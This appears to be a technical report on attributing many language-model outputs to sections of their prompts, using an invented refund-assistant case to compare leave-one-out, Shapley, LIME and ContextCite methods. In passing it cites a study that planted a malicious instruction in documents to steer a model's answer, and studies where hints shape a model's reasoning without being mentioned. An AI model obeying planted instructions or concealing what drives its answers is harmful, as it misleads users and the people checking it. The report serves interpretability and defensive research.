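# Attributing large sets of language-model outputs to parts of their prompts, to find recurring failures and spurious correlations

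## From explaining one output to explaining a thousand

Attribution explains a machine-learning model's output by giving each part of the input a number, also called an attribution, that represents how much that part affected the output. For a large language model, a program that generates text in reply to other text, the input is the prompt, which is everything the model receives before it starts its reply. In a commercial product, the company usually writes most of the prompt and the user adds a few lines. A wrong reply may therefore come from instructions, reference material or examples that the user never sees.

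The simplest kind of attribution only requires rerunning the model with one part of the prompt removed and measuring how much the output changes. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei et al., 2024) applies tests of this kind to generated summaries. In one example, the word "motorway" in the summary depended on the British road number "M54" in the source text, a link that a search for shared words would have missed.

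To compute anything, the engineer has to turn the movement of the output into a number. That number is the output score: a single quantity such as the probability that the model gives the same answer again, or a pass/fail grade. Leave-one-out attribution removes one section of the prompt at a time and records the change in the score. The attribution of section *i* is

*a*ᵢ = *f*(whole prompt) − *f*(prompt without section *i*),

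where *f* is the output score.

Attribution here means identifying what caused an output. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the parts of a text that lead a model to make a statement from the parts that support the statement, as a source cited in a footnote would. The difference matters most when the model has made a mistake. If a model misreads a sentence in a document and then asserts something false, nothing in the document supports the assertion, but deleting the misread sentence should make the assertion much less likely.

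A language model writes piece by piece, and each piece becomes input for the next, so an attribution method can credit the model's own earlier words. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) ran 120 questions through one model and found that 29% of the attribution went to those earlier words and 25% to the question. The model generated those words in response to the prompt, so such figures can understate the prompt's influence. From here on, this report attributes outputs only to parts of the prompt.

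### One refusal, then 1,000 requests

From here on, this report uses an invented case with invented numbers. An online shop uses a language model to decide refund requests. Every prompt has the same five sections: a role statement ("you are a customer service agent"), the refund policy, worked examples of past decisions, the customer's profile, and the customer's message. Only the contents of the profile and message vary between prompts.

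One customer wants a refund for a kettle that arrived broken twelve days ago. The policy allows refunds for thirty days, but the assistant refuses. The engineer runs the same prompt twenty times and gets a refusal in eighteen of them, an output score of 0.90. The score falls to 0.85 without the worked examples, 0.80 without the policy text, and 0.25 without the customer profile, which lists three earlier refunds. Leave-one-out thus gives the profile an attribution of 0.65, compared with 0.05 for the examples and 0.10 for the policy text.

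These attributions are weak evidence that the assistant holds past refunds against customers. They are instance-level, meaning they were computed for one prompt and its output, so they don't show whether the profile matters for other customers, whether it is related to the assistant's mistakes in general, or whether the assistant was wrong to take it into account. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a founding paper on explaining single predictions, already held that one explanation is "not sufficient to evaluate and assess trust in the model as a whole". *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), by the same three researchers, adds that an explanation can be perfectly accurate for one case without indicating which other cases it covers. The kettle result might hold for everyone with an earlier refund, only for people with three, or only when the product is a kettle.

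So the engineer computes attributions for a batch of 1,000 requests. The assistant decided 880 of them correctly and wrongly refused 120. The output score is the probability of the assistant's original decision. Removing the customer's message would leave nothing to decide, so the engineer replaces it with a bland one. A summary statistic, here the mean, reduces each section's attributions to one number.

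| Section | Mean over 880 correct decisions | Mean over 120 wrong refusals | Mean over all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role statement | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Policy text | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Worked examples | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Customer profile | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Customer message | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.48 |

### Reliance, failure and legitimacy

Three different findings can come out of such a table, and people easily take one for another.

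The simplest claim is that the model relies on a section of the prompt. For example, the right-hand column is evidence that the assistant depends heavily on the message and the policy and barely at all on the role statement. We can establish such a claim without knowing which decisions were correct, as long as we have enough prompts, and enough reruns of each, to rule out chance.

Showing that the model relies on a section *more when it fails* is a separate task. Someone has to grade the outputs to determine which refusals were wrong, and the engineer then has to compare those with the correct decisions. Looking at failures alone would mislead. The worked examples have a mean attribution of 0.20 among both the wrong refusals and the correct decisions, so the figure for the wrong refusals is suspicious only if seen by itself. The profile's mean rises from 0.05 among the correct decisions to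 0.40 among the wrong refusals. Across the whole batch it ranks fourth of five, so an engineer who combined all the outputs before splitting them by outcome would probably have overlooked it.

Even a clear difference between the two groups doesn't show that the profile causes the wrong refusals, because customers with long profiles may simply send harder requests. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by keeping the prompts fixed and changing the model. They collected a very small model's failures on a benchmark of explicit instructions, such as a ban on commas, and ran two larger models from the same family on the same prompts. They scored each output by how strongly the model preferred the wrong token (a word or word fragment that a model processes as one unit) over a right one, then averaged the attributions within each of three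 segments: the instruction, the rest of the request, and the answer so far. When a larger model corrected the mistake, all three segments counted against the wrong token on average. When the mistake persisted, the averages were nearly the same at every model size. The comparison uses only about 55 failures, because the rest had no clean pair of tokens to compare, and the method needs access to the model's internals. But averaging by segment and splitting by outcome would work just as well with attributions from reruns.

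Attribution alone cannot establish that the model *ought not* to rely on a section of the prompt. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if there is no causal link between the two things. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, surveyed how machine-learning researchers use the word and found that very few apply this definition. Most use other criteria, which Bell and Wang sort into four kinds: whether the correlation is relevant to the task, whether it holds up on new data, whether a person would use it, and whether using it does harm.

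The four tests can disagree about the refund assistant. Suppose it relies on the number of earlier refunds in the customer's profile. The policy gives that number no role, so it is irrelevant to the task as written, but a human clerk might well look at it, and it might keep predicting fraud for years. If the assistant relies on the customer's postcode instead, the objection from harm is stronger. And if the policy tells the assistant to check the profile for a fraud warning, relying on the profile is correct, and the engineer should look for a misread warning. Telling these cases apart requires the rules of the task, somebody's judgment about them, and finer edits that show which line of the profile affects the output. Below, a spurious dependence means reliance on a feature of the prompt that has no legitimate bearing on the task, which is closest to the test of relevance.

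A dependence can be spurious yet cause almost no visible failures. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into those about atheism and those about Christianity, and was right on 94% of test messages. Explanations of its predictions showed that it relied on words like "Posting", a part of the message header that appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them in the atheism group. Such words still helped on the test messages, which came from the same source. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%. A version trained without many of these words reached 69.0% on the web pages, despite doing worse on the original test (88.6%). Examining only the classifier's mistakes on the newsgroup messages might never have revealed this dependence.

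An assistant can also give wrong outputs while relying on the right part of its prompt. For example, an ambiguous clause in the refund policy could produce dozens of wrong refusals, all with high attributions for the policy text. The remedy is to rewrite the clause.

### Working without a view inside

Removing sections of a prompt and rerunning it works with any model that accepts inputs and returns outputs. Other methods compute attributions from gradients or activations inside the network, and *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out that these methods are incompatible with models behind a closed interface. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), developers released 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through an API, which lets customers use a model without holding a copy of it. This was the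 most common form of release. Models that anyone can download lagged in ability by an average of four months in early 2026, according to the research group Epoch AI. But an engineer explaining the refusals of one deployed model cannot assume that a different model refuses for the same reasons.

Some interfaces return the probabilities of the tokens they generate, which allows a finer output score than text alone, but it is risky to plan on having them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned probabilities on request, and *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that newer families of closed models increasingly restrict them. Some interfaces return probabilities only for the text the model generated, so the engineer cannot score an answer of their own choosing.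 *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) had to work around this limitation. With text alone, the engineer can still grade each answer as right or wrong, or have a second model rate it, as Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) suggest for closed models in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*. The loss may be modest, since Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that some scores computed from text alone gave attributions close to those from the model's own probabilities.

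The engineer does give up knowledge of the mechanism. Tan and colleagues stress that similar behavior can have different internal causes. A model may give too little weight to a relevant passage, give too much to an irrelevant one, or have a bias that has little to do with either. Suppose a wrong refusal persists after the engineer deletes the refund policy. The assistant may have ignored the policy all along, or the policy may have counted in the customer's favor but been outweighed by something else. If the output is scored only as "refused" or "granted", the two cases look identical. Access to the model's internals can separate such cases, though not always. In the same study, Tan and colleagues could not explain a substantial share of the failures on mathematics problems, even after tracing influence through the model layer by layer.

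Two other lines of research use the word attribution for different tasks. Training-data attribution links an output to examples the model learned from. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) shows both this and attribution to the prompt for a single output. Failure attribution, the subject of *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), looks for the step where an AI agent's multi-step run went wrong.

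### From classifiers to generated text

The methods were first used on classifiers, models that choose one label from a fixed list. LIME (Ribeiro and colleagues, 2016) explained one prediction at a time. A year later, SHAP united LIME's approach with Shapley values, a concept from game theory that researchers were already using to explain predictions. The LIME paper also made an early attempt to combine explanations. It added up each word's weights across many documents, took the square root, and used the result to pick a small, varied set of explanations for a person to read. Others tried averages, and spectral relevance analysis clustered the explanations of image classifiers. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) showed why simple combinations work poorly. Sums favor common words such as "the", which collect a little noise at every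 occurrence, and averages favor words that occur once and happen to score highly. Prompt sections that appear exactly once in every prompt avoid the problem of unequal frequency, though not the noise. Around 2024, researchers extended the methods to generated text, still one output at a time, in work such as *ContextCite*. Work on many prompts is more recent. In 2026, Lauziere and colleagues ran 8,192 variants of a prompt for a single sum through two models, and Tan and colleagues gathered 926 failures from four benchmarks and found about a fifth of the failures clean enough to analyze.

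### The procedure

For a batch like the shop's 1,000 requests, the work goes in this order:

1. Divide the prompts into sections that match across the batch, choose the output score, and decide what will stand in for a removed section.
2. Run each prompt with different sections missing and compute the attributions. A mask, a list of ones and zeros, records which sections were present in each run.
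3. Repeat the runs to separate real effects from the model's random variation. This is where the cost mounts: six versions of each prompt (one whole, five with a section removed or replaced) at twenty runs apiece come to 120,000 calls for the shop.
4. Combine the attributions with a summary statistic, keeping failures and successes apart. An engineer who can write new prompts as well as collect old ones can also measure the effects of sections directly, with a set designed for the purpose.
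5. Group the failures by what the model relied on, to find recurring failures: the same kind of wrong output, across many prompts, for what seems to be the same reason.
6. Decide whether each recurring dependence is legitimate, and test the suspect ones with fresh edits. For the refund assistant, that could mean sending the same requests again with the number of earlier refunds set to zero.

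## Choosing the prompt sections, the output score and the edit

The first step of the procedure is to choose the prompt sections, the output score, and the edit that removes a section. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents an attribution tool that treats these as separate, replaceable parts. Changing any of them can change the attributions, even if the model, the prompt and the reply stay the same. An engineer therefore has to keep track of the choices used for each attribution and, when working with a batch, make the same choices for every prompt. For example, averaging attributions for the decision with attributions for the wording of the letter gives a number that measures neither effect.

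### Sections that match across prompts

Tokens make poor sections because a token may be only part of a word. A tutorial for Captum, a software library for explaining models, uses a prompt about a man who lives in Palm Coast, Florida. The tokenizer can split "Palm" into "Pal" and "m", and deleting either one leaves the name of a town that doesn't exist. Larger sections also take less computation to test. A prompt of 200 tokens has 2²⁰⁰ possible combinations of kept and removed tokens, but grouping the tokens into eight sections, as in an example from Vitale and colleagues, reduces this to 2⁸, or 256.

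In a batch, sections also have to be matched across prompts. The 57th token of one prompt has no counterpart in the next, and the fourth sentence usually doesn't either. For requests written in ordinary English, Vitale and colleagues have a language model split the text into meaningful pieces and number them from zero. They then check that the pieces, joined in order, reproduce the original exactly, because the sections have to cover the whole text without overlapping or rewording it. This works well for one prompt, but piece 3 may be a rule about file names in one request and a description of the output in another, so averaging over piece 3 across requests would be useless.

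If a company builds its prompts from a template, the template's slots show which pieces correspond across prompts. Captum lets users write a prompt with named slots, such as occupation or city, and fill them differently each time. In the refund case, a ten-word complaint and a 400-word complaint both go under "customer message". Without a template, someone has to sort the pieces into a fixed list of roles, by their headings or with a second language model, and check a sample by hand. If a line of policy is misfiled under "worked examples", its effect is attributed to the examples.

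Matched sections can still differ in length, and deleting 400 words is a bigger edit than deleting ten. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues ranked pieces of unequal size, they divided each attribution by the number of tokens in the piece. Dividing helps find short, influential passages, but it would lower a long refund policy's rank even if one of its clauses determined the output in every case. Keeping the undivided attributions and recording the lengths beside them is probably safer.

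Some prompts will lack a section. Suppose the shop starts accepting requests from people without an account, and 400 of the next 1,000 prompts have no customer profile. Deleting a profile that isn't there changes nothing, so the engineer might record a zero for each of those prompts. The mean change would then fall from 0.15 over the 600 prompts with profiles to 0.09 over the whole batch. The lower figure combines how often the profile occurs with how much it affects the score when it does. Leaving the 400 entries blank avoids this. But people without accounts may send different kinds of requests, so a fair comparison between the profile and the policy should use the same 600 prompts.

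### From coarse sections to fine ones

Large sections are cheap to test but say little about which line matters. Monteiro Paes and colleagues deal with this in their method, MExGen, by starting coarse and splitting only the pieces that look important. MExGen first computes attributions for, say, whole sentences, and rescales them so that the lowest becomes −1 and the highest becomes 1:

*s*ᵢ = 2 × (*a*ᵢ − lowest) / (highest − lowest) − 1.

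MExGen then splits a sentence into phrases or words if its score is among the *k* highest and, once rescaled, reaches a set threshold. It leaves the other sentences whole and computes attributions again for the mixture. It split at most three sentences per article in tests on summaries written by a small model, and the top quarter of sentences in tests with larger models.

This rule never splits a sentence with a strong negative effect on the output, since its score is −1. When the output is a mistake, that sentence may be the one that should have prevented it. A section can also stay whole because two of its lines have opposite effects that nearly cancel out.

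Using MExGen separately on each prompt of a batch might split the profile in one prompt and the policy in another, leaving few pieces to compare across prompts. The engineer can instead combine the coarse attributions first, and then split the same section in every prompt. For the refund assistant, the profile has the highest mean attribution across the 120 wrong refusals, so the engineer splits it into, for example, address, order history, earlier refunds and account notes. Testing these four parts on the 120 wrong refusals and 120 correct decisions, with twenty runs per part on each prompt, takes 19,200 more calls.

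MExGen also lets users exclude parts of the prompt from attribution. In their experiments, Monteiro Paes and colleagues excluded system prompts, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of the user's text. That was reasonable for explaining which part of a news article led to a summary, but the shop's refund policy and worked examples are in its system prompt, so the shop has to include the system prompt in the attribution.

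### A number for the output

If the interface can return the probability of a given text, a natural output score is how likely the model is to write its original reply again. A reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which is the starting point of Cohen-Wang and colleagues. MExGen takes logarithms and averages them over the ℓ tokens of the reply:

*S* = (1/ℓ) × Σₜ log *p*(token *t* | prompt, earlier tokens of the reply).

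Averaging token scores instead of summing them only changes the scale for a single reply, but across a batch it changes how much each reply counts relative to the others. With sums, a 200-token reply counts twenty times as much as a ten-token reply whose average shifted by the same amount.

Whether to take logarithms at all is a similar choice. In leave-one-out attribution, it cannot change the ranking of sections within one prompt, because whichever removal lowers the probability most also lowers its logarithm most. It can change the ranking over a batch, as two invented requests are enough to show:

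| Probability of the original decision | Whole prompt | Without policy text | Without customer profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Request B | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Removing the policy lowers the probability by 0.205 on average, and removing the profile lowers it by 0.095, so the policy looks more important. In natural logarithms, the average drops are 0.35 for the policy and 1.21 for the profile, so the profile looks more important. Logarithms give great weight to Request B, where the assistant happened to make a decision it rarely makes. Plain probabilities therefore seem better for finding what usually drives decisions.

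If the model returns only text, the engineer can generate a new reply from the edited prompt and measure how similar it is to the old one. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried five such measures. One compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and another, BERTScore, compares embeddings token by token. Two use a second model to estimate how probable the old reply is given the new one. The last estimates whether one reply logically follows from the other. On news summaries, the two embedding measures ranked the parts of an article in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 means identical order, 0 means no relation). They correlated less well with the ranking from the model's own probabilities, at 0.58, and the other measures did no better. The researchers recommend using probabilities where they are available. When they surveyed 88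 machine-learning practitioners, 57% thought BERTScore gave the more faithful explanations and 35% preferred probabilities, but the survey measured how convincing the explanations looked rather than how accurate they were.

Similarity is a risky score for decisions. "We are sorry about your kettle and will refund you" and "We are sorry about your kettle but cannot refund you" share most of their words but give opposite decisions. The engineer should extract the decision from each reply and score that.

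A pass/fail grade does this, but it can be too coarse. Vitale and colleagues rejected it for generated code because the programs from the original and edited prompts may both fail, and two scores of 0 give no information about the edit. Averaging the grade over twenty runs helps because the resulting pass rate can change gradually, but not for tasks that the model fails every time.

Grading for correctness also changes the sign of some attributions. So far, the refund assistant's output score has been the probability of its original decision, whether or not that decision was right. Suppose the engineer scores the probability of the *correct* decision instead. Because there are only two possible decisions, every attribution among the wrong refusals changes sign. The profile's 0.40 becomes −0.40, and its mean over all 1,000 requests falls from 0.09 to about zero ((880 × 0.05 − 120 × 0.40) /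 1,000 = −0.004). Both means are right, because the profile supports whatever the assistant decides but on balance neither helps nor harms accuracy. An engineer who saw only the mean near zero might think the assistant ignores the profile.

Another option is to score the contrast between the wrong answer and the right one, for instance log *p*(refuse) − log *p*(grant), as Tan and colleagues did in their study of benchmark failures. This is useful when an edit makes the model do something else entirely. If the assistant starts asking for an order number, refusals and grants may become rarer in the same proportion. The probability of refusal then falls, but the contrast stays the same because the ratio of refusals to grants hasn't changed.

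### Scoring the old reply or generating a new one

Scoring the old reply under an edited prompt measures how likely the model would be to write exactly those words. It takes one pass through the model and no random sampling. But *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* warns that the score drops sharply if the edit leads the model to express the same idea in other words. If the worked examples all begin "Thank you for contacting us", removing them could make the old reply much less likely without changing any decisions. Generating new replies and grading their decisions measures what the assistant would do under the edited prompt. This is the better test for the shop, although it takes more compute and adds random variation.

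The difference grows when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Call the prompt *x*, the reasoning *r* and the answer *y*. If the model starts afresh, then

*P*(*y* | *x*) = Σᵣ *P*(*r* | *x*) × *P*(*y* | *x*, *r*),

where the sum runs over everything the model might write as reasoning. Editing the prompt can change both factors. If the engineer keeps the old reasoning in place and only recomputes the answer, the first factor drops out. In the kettle case, the assistant might have written that the customer "has a pattern of claims". With that sentence still there, deleting the profile might lower the refusal rate only from 0.90 to 0.85, whereas in fresh runs it fell to 0.25. The engineer would wrongly conclude that the profile hardly mattered.

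There is good evidence that part of a prompt can influence a model's answer through its reasoning. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) took 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, made a model more likely to choose a particular wrong answer. For each question, they picked out reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question *without* the hint, followed by the first part of that reasoning, and let it finish 100 times. The more of the old reasoning they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, so the hint's effect didn't come from any single sentence.

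*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) reports the same kind of test on medical questions. When the misleading text was a made-up clinical claim, the probability of the wrong answer typically reached one half about a third of the way through the reasoning. When the text just asserted the wrong answer, this happened almost three quarters of the way through. The test used only 20 pieces of reasoning for each type of text and had no comparison with reasoning written without misleading text, so part of the later rise may just reflect when the model normally settles on an answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) also reports that reasoning can carry part of a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. Searching the assistant's reasoning for the word "profile" therefore can't replace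 rerunning the assistant.

Keeping the old reasoning and comparing the result with fresh runs shows how much of a section's effect passes through the reasoning. But the combination can be unnatural, since the old reasoning may discuss a profile that the prompt no longer contains. Macar and colleagues found that sentences inserted into a model's reasoning from elsewhere had small and unstable effects compared with sentences the model produced itself at that point. Providers of the most advanced closed models also withhold the full reasoning, as Linzmayer and Elhadad point out, so customers can only run the whole process again.

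### The Attribution Contract

Nguyen proposes that anyone who publishes attributions for a language model should state five things, which together make up what Nguyen calls an Attribution Contract. Here they are for two ways of studying the refund assistant:

| Element | Scoring the old letter | Generating new replies |
|---|---|---|
| Model score | Average log-probability of the letter's tokens | Share of twenty runs with the original decision |
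| What stays fixed | The letter, word for word | Nothing the model wrote |
| Output to explain | The wording of the letter | The decision |
| How the model generates | One token at a time, left to right | One token at a time, left to right |
| What can receive attribution | The five prompt sections | The five prompt sections |

The fourth element matters because some language models don't generate text from left to right. Diffusion models, for example, refine a whole passage in stages, so a stage can receive attribution too.

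The last element explains the finding that a model's own earlier words can receive more attribution than the question. Nguyen illustrates it with a translation of "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier word can receive attribution, much of the attribution for "noir" goes to "Le chien est", which makes an adjective likely, but if only the prompt can receive it, most goes to "black". The 120-question experiment used OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, with answers of at most 16 tokens. The model's own words received 29% of the attribution, the question 25%, the system prompt 10%, and formatting tokens, which carry no content, 36%.

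Nguyen then repeated the calculation with the model's own words held fixed and excluded from attribution. This changed the ranking of the prompt's tokens. On average, only about half of the five highest-ranked tokens stayed in the top five, and the rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.63. So an engineer cannot get attributions to the prompt by computing attributions for all tokens and then discarding those for the model's own words.

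The experiment used integrated gradients, which moves the input in small steps from a blank to the real text and adds up how sensitive the output is to each token along the way. The percentages may well differ for other methods, other models or longer answers. The lesson still applies to reruns, because the ambiguity comes from how language models write. An engineer who removes pieces of text and scores the old letter must also decide whether the letter's earlier sentences can be removed.

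The contract has no separate entry for what replaces a removed section. With reruns, that choice can matter as much as the other five.

### What to put in place of a section

The simplest edit is to delete the section. MExGen does this, and so do Vitale and colleagues, who acknowledge that the resulting inputs may be partly unlike anything in the model's training. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) illustrates the concern with an extreme case, a classifier trained to label single words as positive or negative. To measure how much a word matters, someone replaces it with a special "mask" symbol that never appeared in the classifier's sentiment training. The output for that symbol can reflect earlier training, yet every word's attribution is measured against it.

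Today's language models are trained on far more varied text than earlier models, so a prompt with a missing paragraph is less unlike their training data. A gap can still change the output in misleading ways. If the role statement tells the assistant to "apply the policy below" and the policy is missing, the assistant may apologize for a missing document or answer from general information about other shops. Removing a section can therefore require editing the text around it. A Captum example about film reviews removes the line introducing the worked examples when it removes all the examples.

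Replacing a section with filler preserves the prompt's structure, but few fillers are neutral. For example, "No customer profile available" might suggest an unverified customer and make a refusal more likely. Another model can fill the gap with plausible words instead, but when Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried this with BERT, an older language model, they saw no measurable benefit over leaving the words out.

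Paraphrasing a section shows how much of an effect might come from editing the text at all. It can't show whether the assistant relies on what the section says, because it keeps the meaning and changes only the wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model's answer changed in 14.9% of cases. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, the answer changed in 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable rate. They argue that every edit makes incidental changes of wording along with the intended change, so they compare each edit with paraphrases that alter about the same share of tokens.

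The engineer can also take the replacement from another prompt in the batch. Another customer's profile is real text in the right format, but it may not fit the rest of the prompt. For example, the customer may be complaining about a kettle when the new profile lists only a lamp. Captum's tutorial deals with a small version of this problem by changing linked details together, so that a new city always comes with the right state. For the shop, that would mean replacing the earlier refunds with the other customer's but keeping the disputed order.

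A swap measures the effect of this profile compared with another one. In Captum's example, living in Palm Coast rather than Seattle makes a model more likely to predict that someone plays golf, and less likely to predict hiking. Averaging over several randomly drawn replacements makes the result less dependent on any one of them. But a swap can't detect reliance on anything that all the profiles share, and it can't measure the effect of the role statement, the policy or the worked examples, which are identical in every prompt. The shop therefore needs different edits for different sections, which limits comparisons between sections. The engineer deleted the policy but replaced the customer's message with a bland one, so the means of 0.41 for the policy and 0.48 for the message don't show that the message matters more.

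Over a batch, an unnatural edit does more harm than it might seem to. For prompt *n*, the measured attribution of a section is roughly

*a*ₙ = *e*ₙ + *b* + noise,

where *e*ₙ is the effect of losing the section's content and *b* is the effect of the edit's oddity, which is similar every time. Averaging over more prompts shrinks the noise but leaves *b* untouched. Suppose that deleting the profile leaves an empty heading, and that this alone lowers the probability of the original decision by 0.04. If attributions vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3, the mean over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 0.01. The artifact would then stand four standard errors above zero and look like a solid finding.

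It would also account for most of the profile's mean of 0.05 among the correct decisions, but not for the 0.40 among the wrong refusals. Subtracting one group's mean from the other's removes *b* only if the empty heading disturbs both kinds of request equally. A quick check is to repeat part of the batch with a different edit, such as swapping profiles instead of deleting them. If the profile's mean among the wrong refusals stays high, the empty heading can't be the reason.

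## Computing attributions for each output

Once the engineer has chosen the sections, output score and edit, they can describe any test run by its mask. For the refund prompt, the mask 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 keeps everything except the policy text. Attribution methods differ in which masks they run and how they combine the resulting scores into one number per section. These choices determine how much compute a batch needs and which kinds of influence the attributions can miss.

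### Leave-one-out and a rule stated twice

Leave-one-out needs the fewest runs, one with the whole prompt and one for each of its *d* sections with that section removed. Every test prompt stays close to the real one, and each result shows the practical effect of deleting one section and nothing else.

Leave-one-out can miss the effect of sections that convey the same rule. Suppose the shop requires customers to attach a receipt, and the prompt conveys this rule in both the policy text and the worked examples. For a customer without a receipt, the probability of a refusal is 0.2 with neither section in the prompt, and 0.9 with either or both. Deleting only one section leaves the probability at 0.9, because the other still conveys the rule. Leave-one-out therefore gives both sections an attribution of 0, although together they raise the probability by 0.7.

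Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, planted the same malicious instruction at five random places in long documents, so that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave a wrong answer of their choosing. Each method then had to name the five 100-word passages that contributed most to the answer. Only 17% to 21% of the passages picked by leave-one-out contained any of the planted text, because deleting one copy of the instruction had little effect while the other four remained.

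A batch makes the problem worse. Averaging over many prompts reduces random error, but these zeros contain none, since 0 is the correct effect of each single deletion. The shop builds its prompts from a template, so the rule appears twice in every prompt, and both sections get 0 on each of 1,000 requests without receipts. The mean and the mean absolute value are therefore both 0, and separating the wrong refusals from the correct ones changes nothing. An engineer might reasonably decide that neither section matters, delete both to shorten the prompt, and see refusals of these requests fall from 90% to 20%. Prompt writers often repeat the rules they care about most, so the hidden rule may well be important.

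### Shapley values

Shapley values deal with redundancy by testing each section in many different company. The formula is

φᵢ = Σ_R [ |*R*|! × (*d* − |*R*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *f*(*R* and *i*) − *f*(*R*) ],

where *f* is again the output score, *R* runs over every possible set of the other sections, including the empty set, and |*R*| is the number of sections in it. The factorials look forbidding but have a simple meaning. Imagine building the prompt by adding the sections in a random order, and noting how much the score rises when section *i* joins. The Shapley value is the average rise over all possible orders.

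For the receipt rule, the policy text and the examples can be added in two orders. Whichever section comes first raises the probability of a refusal by 0.7, from 0.2 to 0.9, and the other then adds nothing. Each section therefore gets the average, (0.7 + 0) / 2 = 0.35. The two values add up to 0.7, the full effect of having both sections, as Shapley values always do.

They do not reveal how the sections work together, though. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that infers that Alice is taller than Charlie from two separate statements, that Alice is taller than Bob and that Bob is taller than Charlie. Neither statement is enough alone. Suppose again that the score is 0.9 with both and 0.2 otherwise:

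| Attribution of each section | Either section is enough | Both sections are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0.70 |
| Adding the section to neither | 0.70 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The Shapley values are the same in both columns, but the engineer would want to treat the two cases differently. Deleting one of the two sections leaves the effect intact if they are redundant, but removes it entirely if they depend on each other. Both Shapley values and leave-one-out attributions are therefore worth computing. If a section has a high Shapley value and a leave-one-out attribution near zero, something else in the prompt probably has the same effect.

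Shapley values also rely heavily on unusual prompts. With eight sections, *R* can contain anywhere from zero to seven of the others, and each size gets equal weight, so half of the weight falls on prompts missing at least half of their sections. The refund assistant might receive a customer's message and a role statement but no policy, and its response may be poor evidence of how it behaves in the shop.

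The exact calculation needs all 2ᵈ masks, so people usually average over a sample of random orders instead. A small sample can be inaccurate. In the test with planted instructions, precision (the share of picked passages that contained planted text) was 68% to 79% when Shapley values came from five random orders and 93% to 98% when they came from twenty.

### Surrogate regression

A surrogate regression runs a random selection of masks and fits a simple formula to the scores:

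*g*(*v*) = *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*_d*v*_d.

Here *v*₁ to *v*_d are the entries of the mask, and the fitted weight *w*ᵢ is the attribution of section *i*. The engineer fits a separate formula for each prompt, unlike in a regression over a designed set of prompts.

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, gives more influence to runs that resemble the original prompt. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of the method and its many variants, give the standard recipe. Each mask receives the weight

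π(*v*) = exp(−*D*² / σ²),

where *D* is the distance between the mask and a mask of all ones. For lists of ones and zeros, *D*² is just the number of missing sections. LIME then chooses the formula that minimizes the weighted squared error, Σ π(*v*) × (*f*(*v*) − *g*(*v*))².

The width σ is easy to overlook, but it can greatly change LIME's attributions. If LIME runs all four masks for the receipt rule with a very large σ, each section gets 0.35, the same as its Shapley value. With σ = 1 each gets 0.19, and with σ = 0.5 only 0.01. This happens because a narrow width gives almost no weight to the run with both sections missing, which is the only run that shows the rule's effect. A software's default σ could therefore bring back the blind spot of leave-one-out that an engineer chose LIME to avoid.

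Knab and colleagues also note that repeated runs can give different explanations because the masks are random, and that a straight-line formula may fit the model poorly. The engineer can check the fit by holding back a few masks and comparing the formula's predicted scores for them with the actual ones.

*ContextCite*, by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, adapts this approach to generated text. It draws masks uniformly, so that each piece of text has an even chance of being present, and doesn't weight them by distance. It also replaces the probability *p* of the original reply with its log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), because a straight line can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. Finally, it fits the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that minimizes

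Σ (log-odds of *f*(*v*) − *g*(*v*))² + λ × (|*w*₁| + … + |*w*_d|).

The last term penalizes every nonzero weight, so pieces with little effect get a weight of exactly zero. This sparsity works because a statement usually depends on only a few pieces of the text. In one example, a model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. *ContextCite* used only 32 masks to find two sentences that were mainly responsible for the answer. Ordinary regression could not have determined 98 separate weights from 32 runs.

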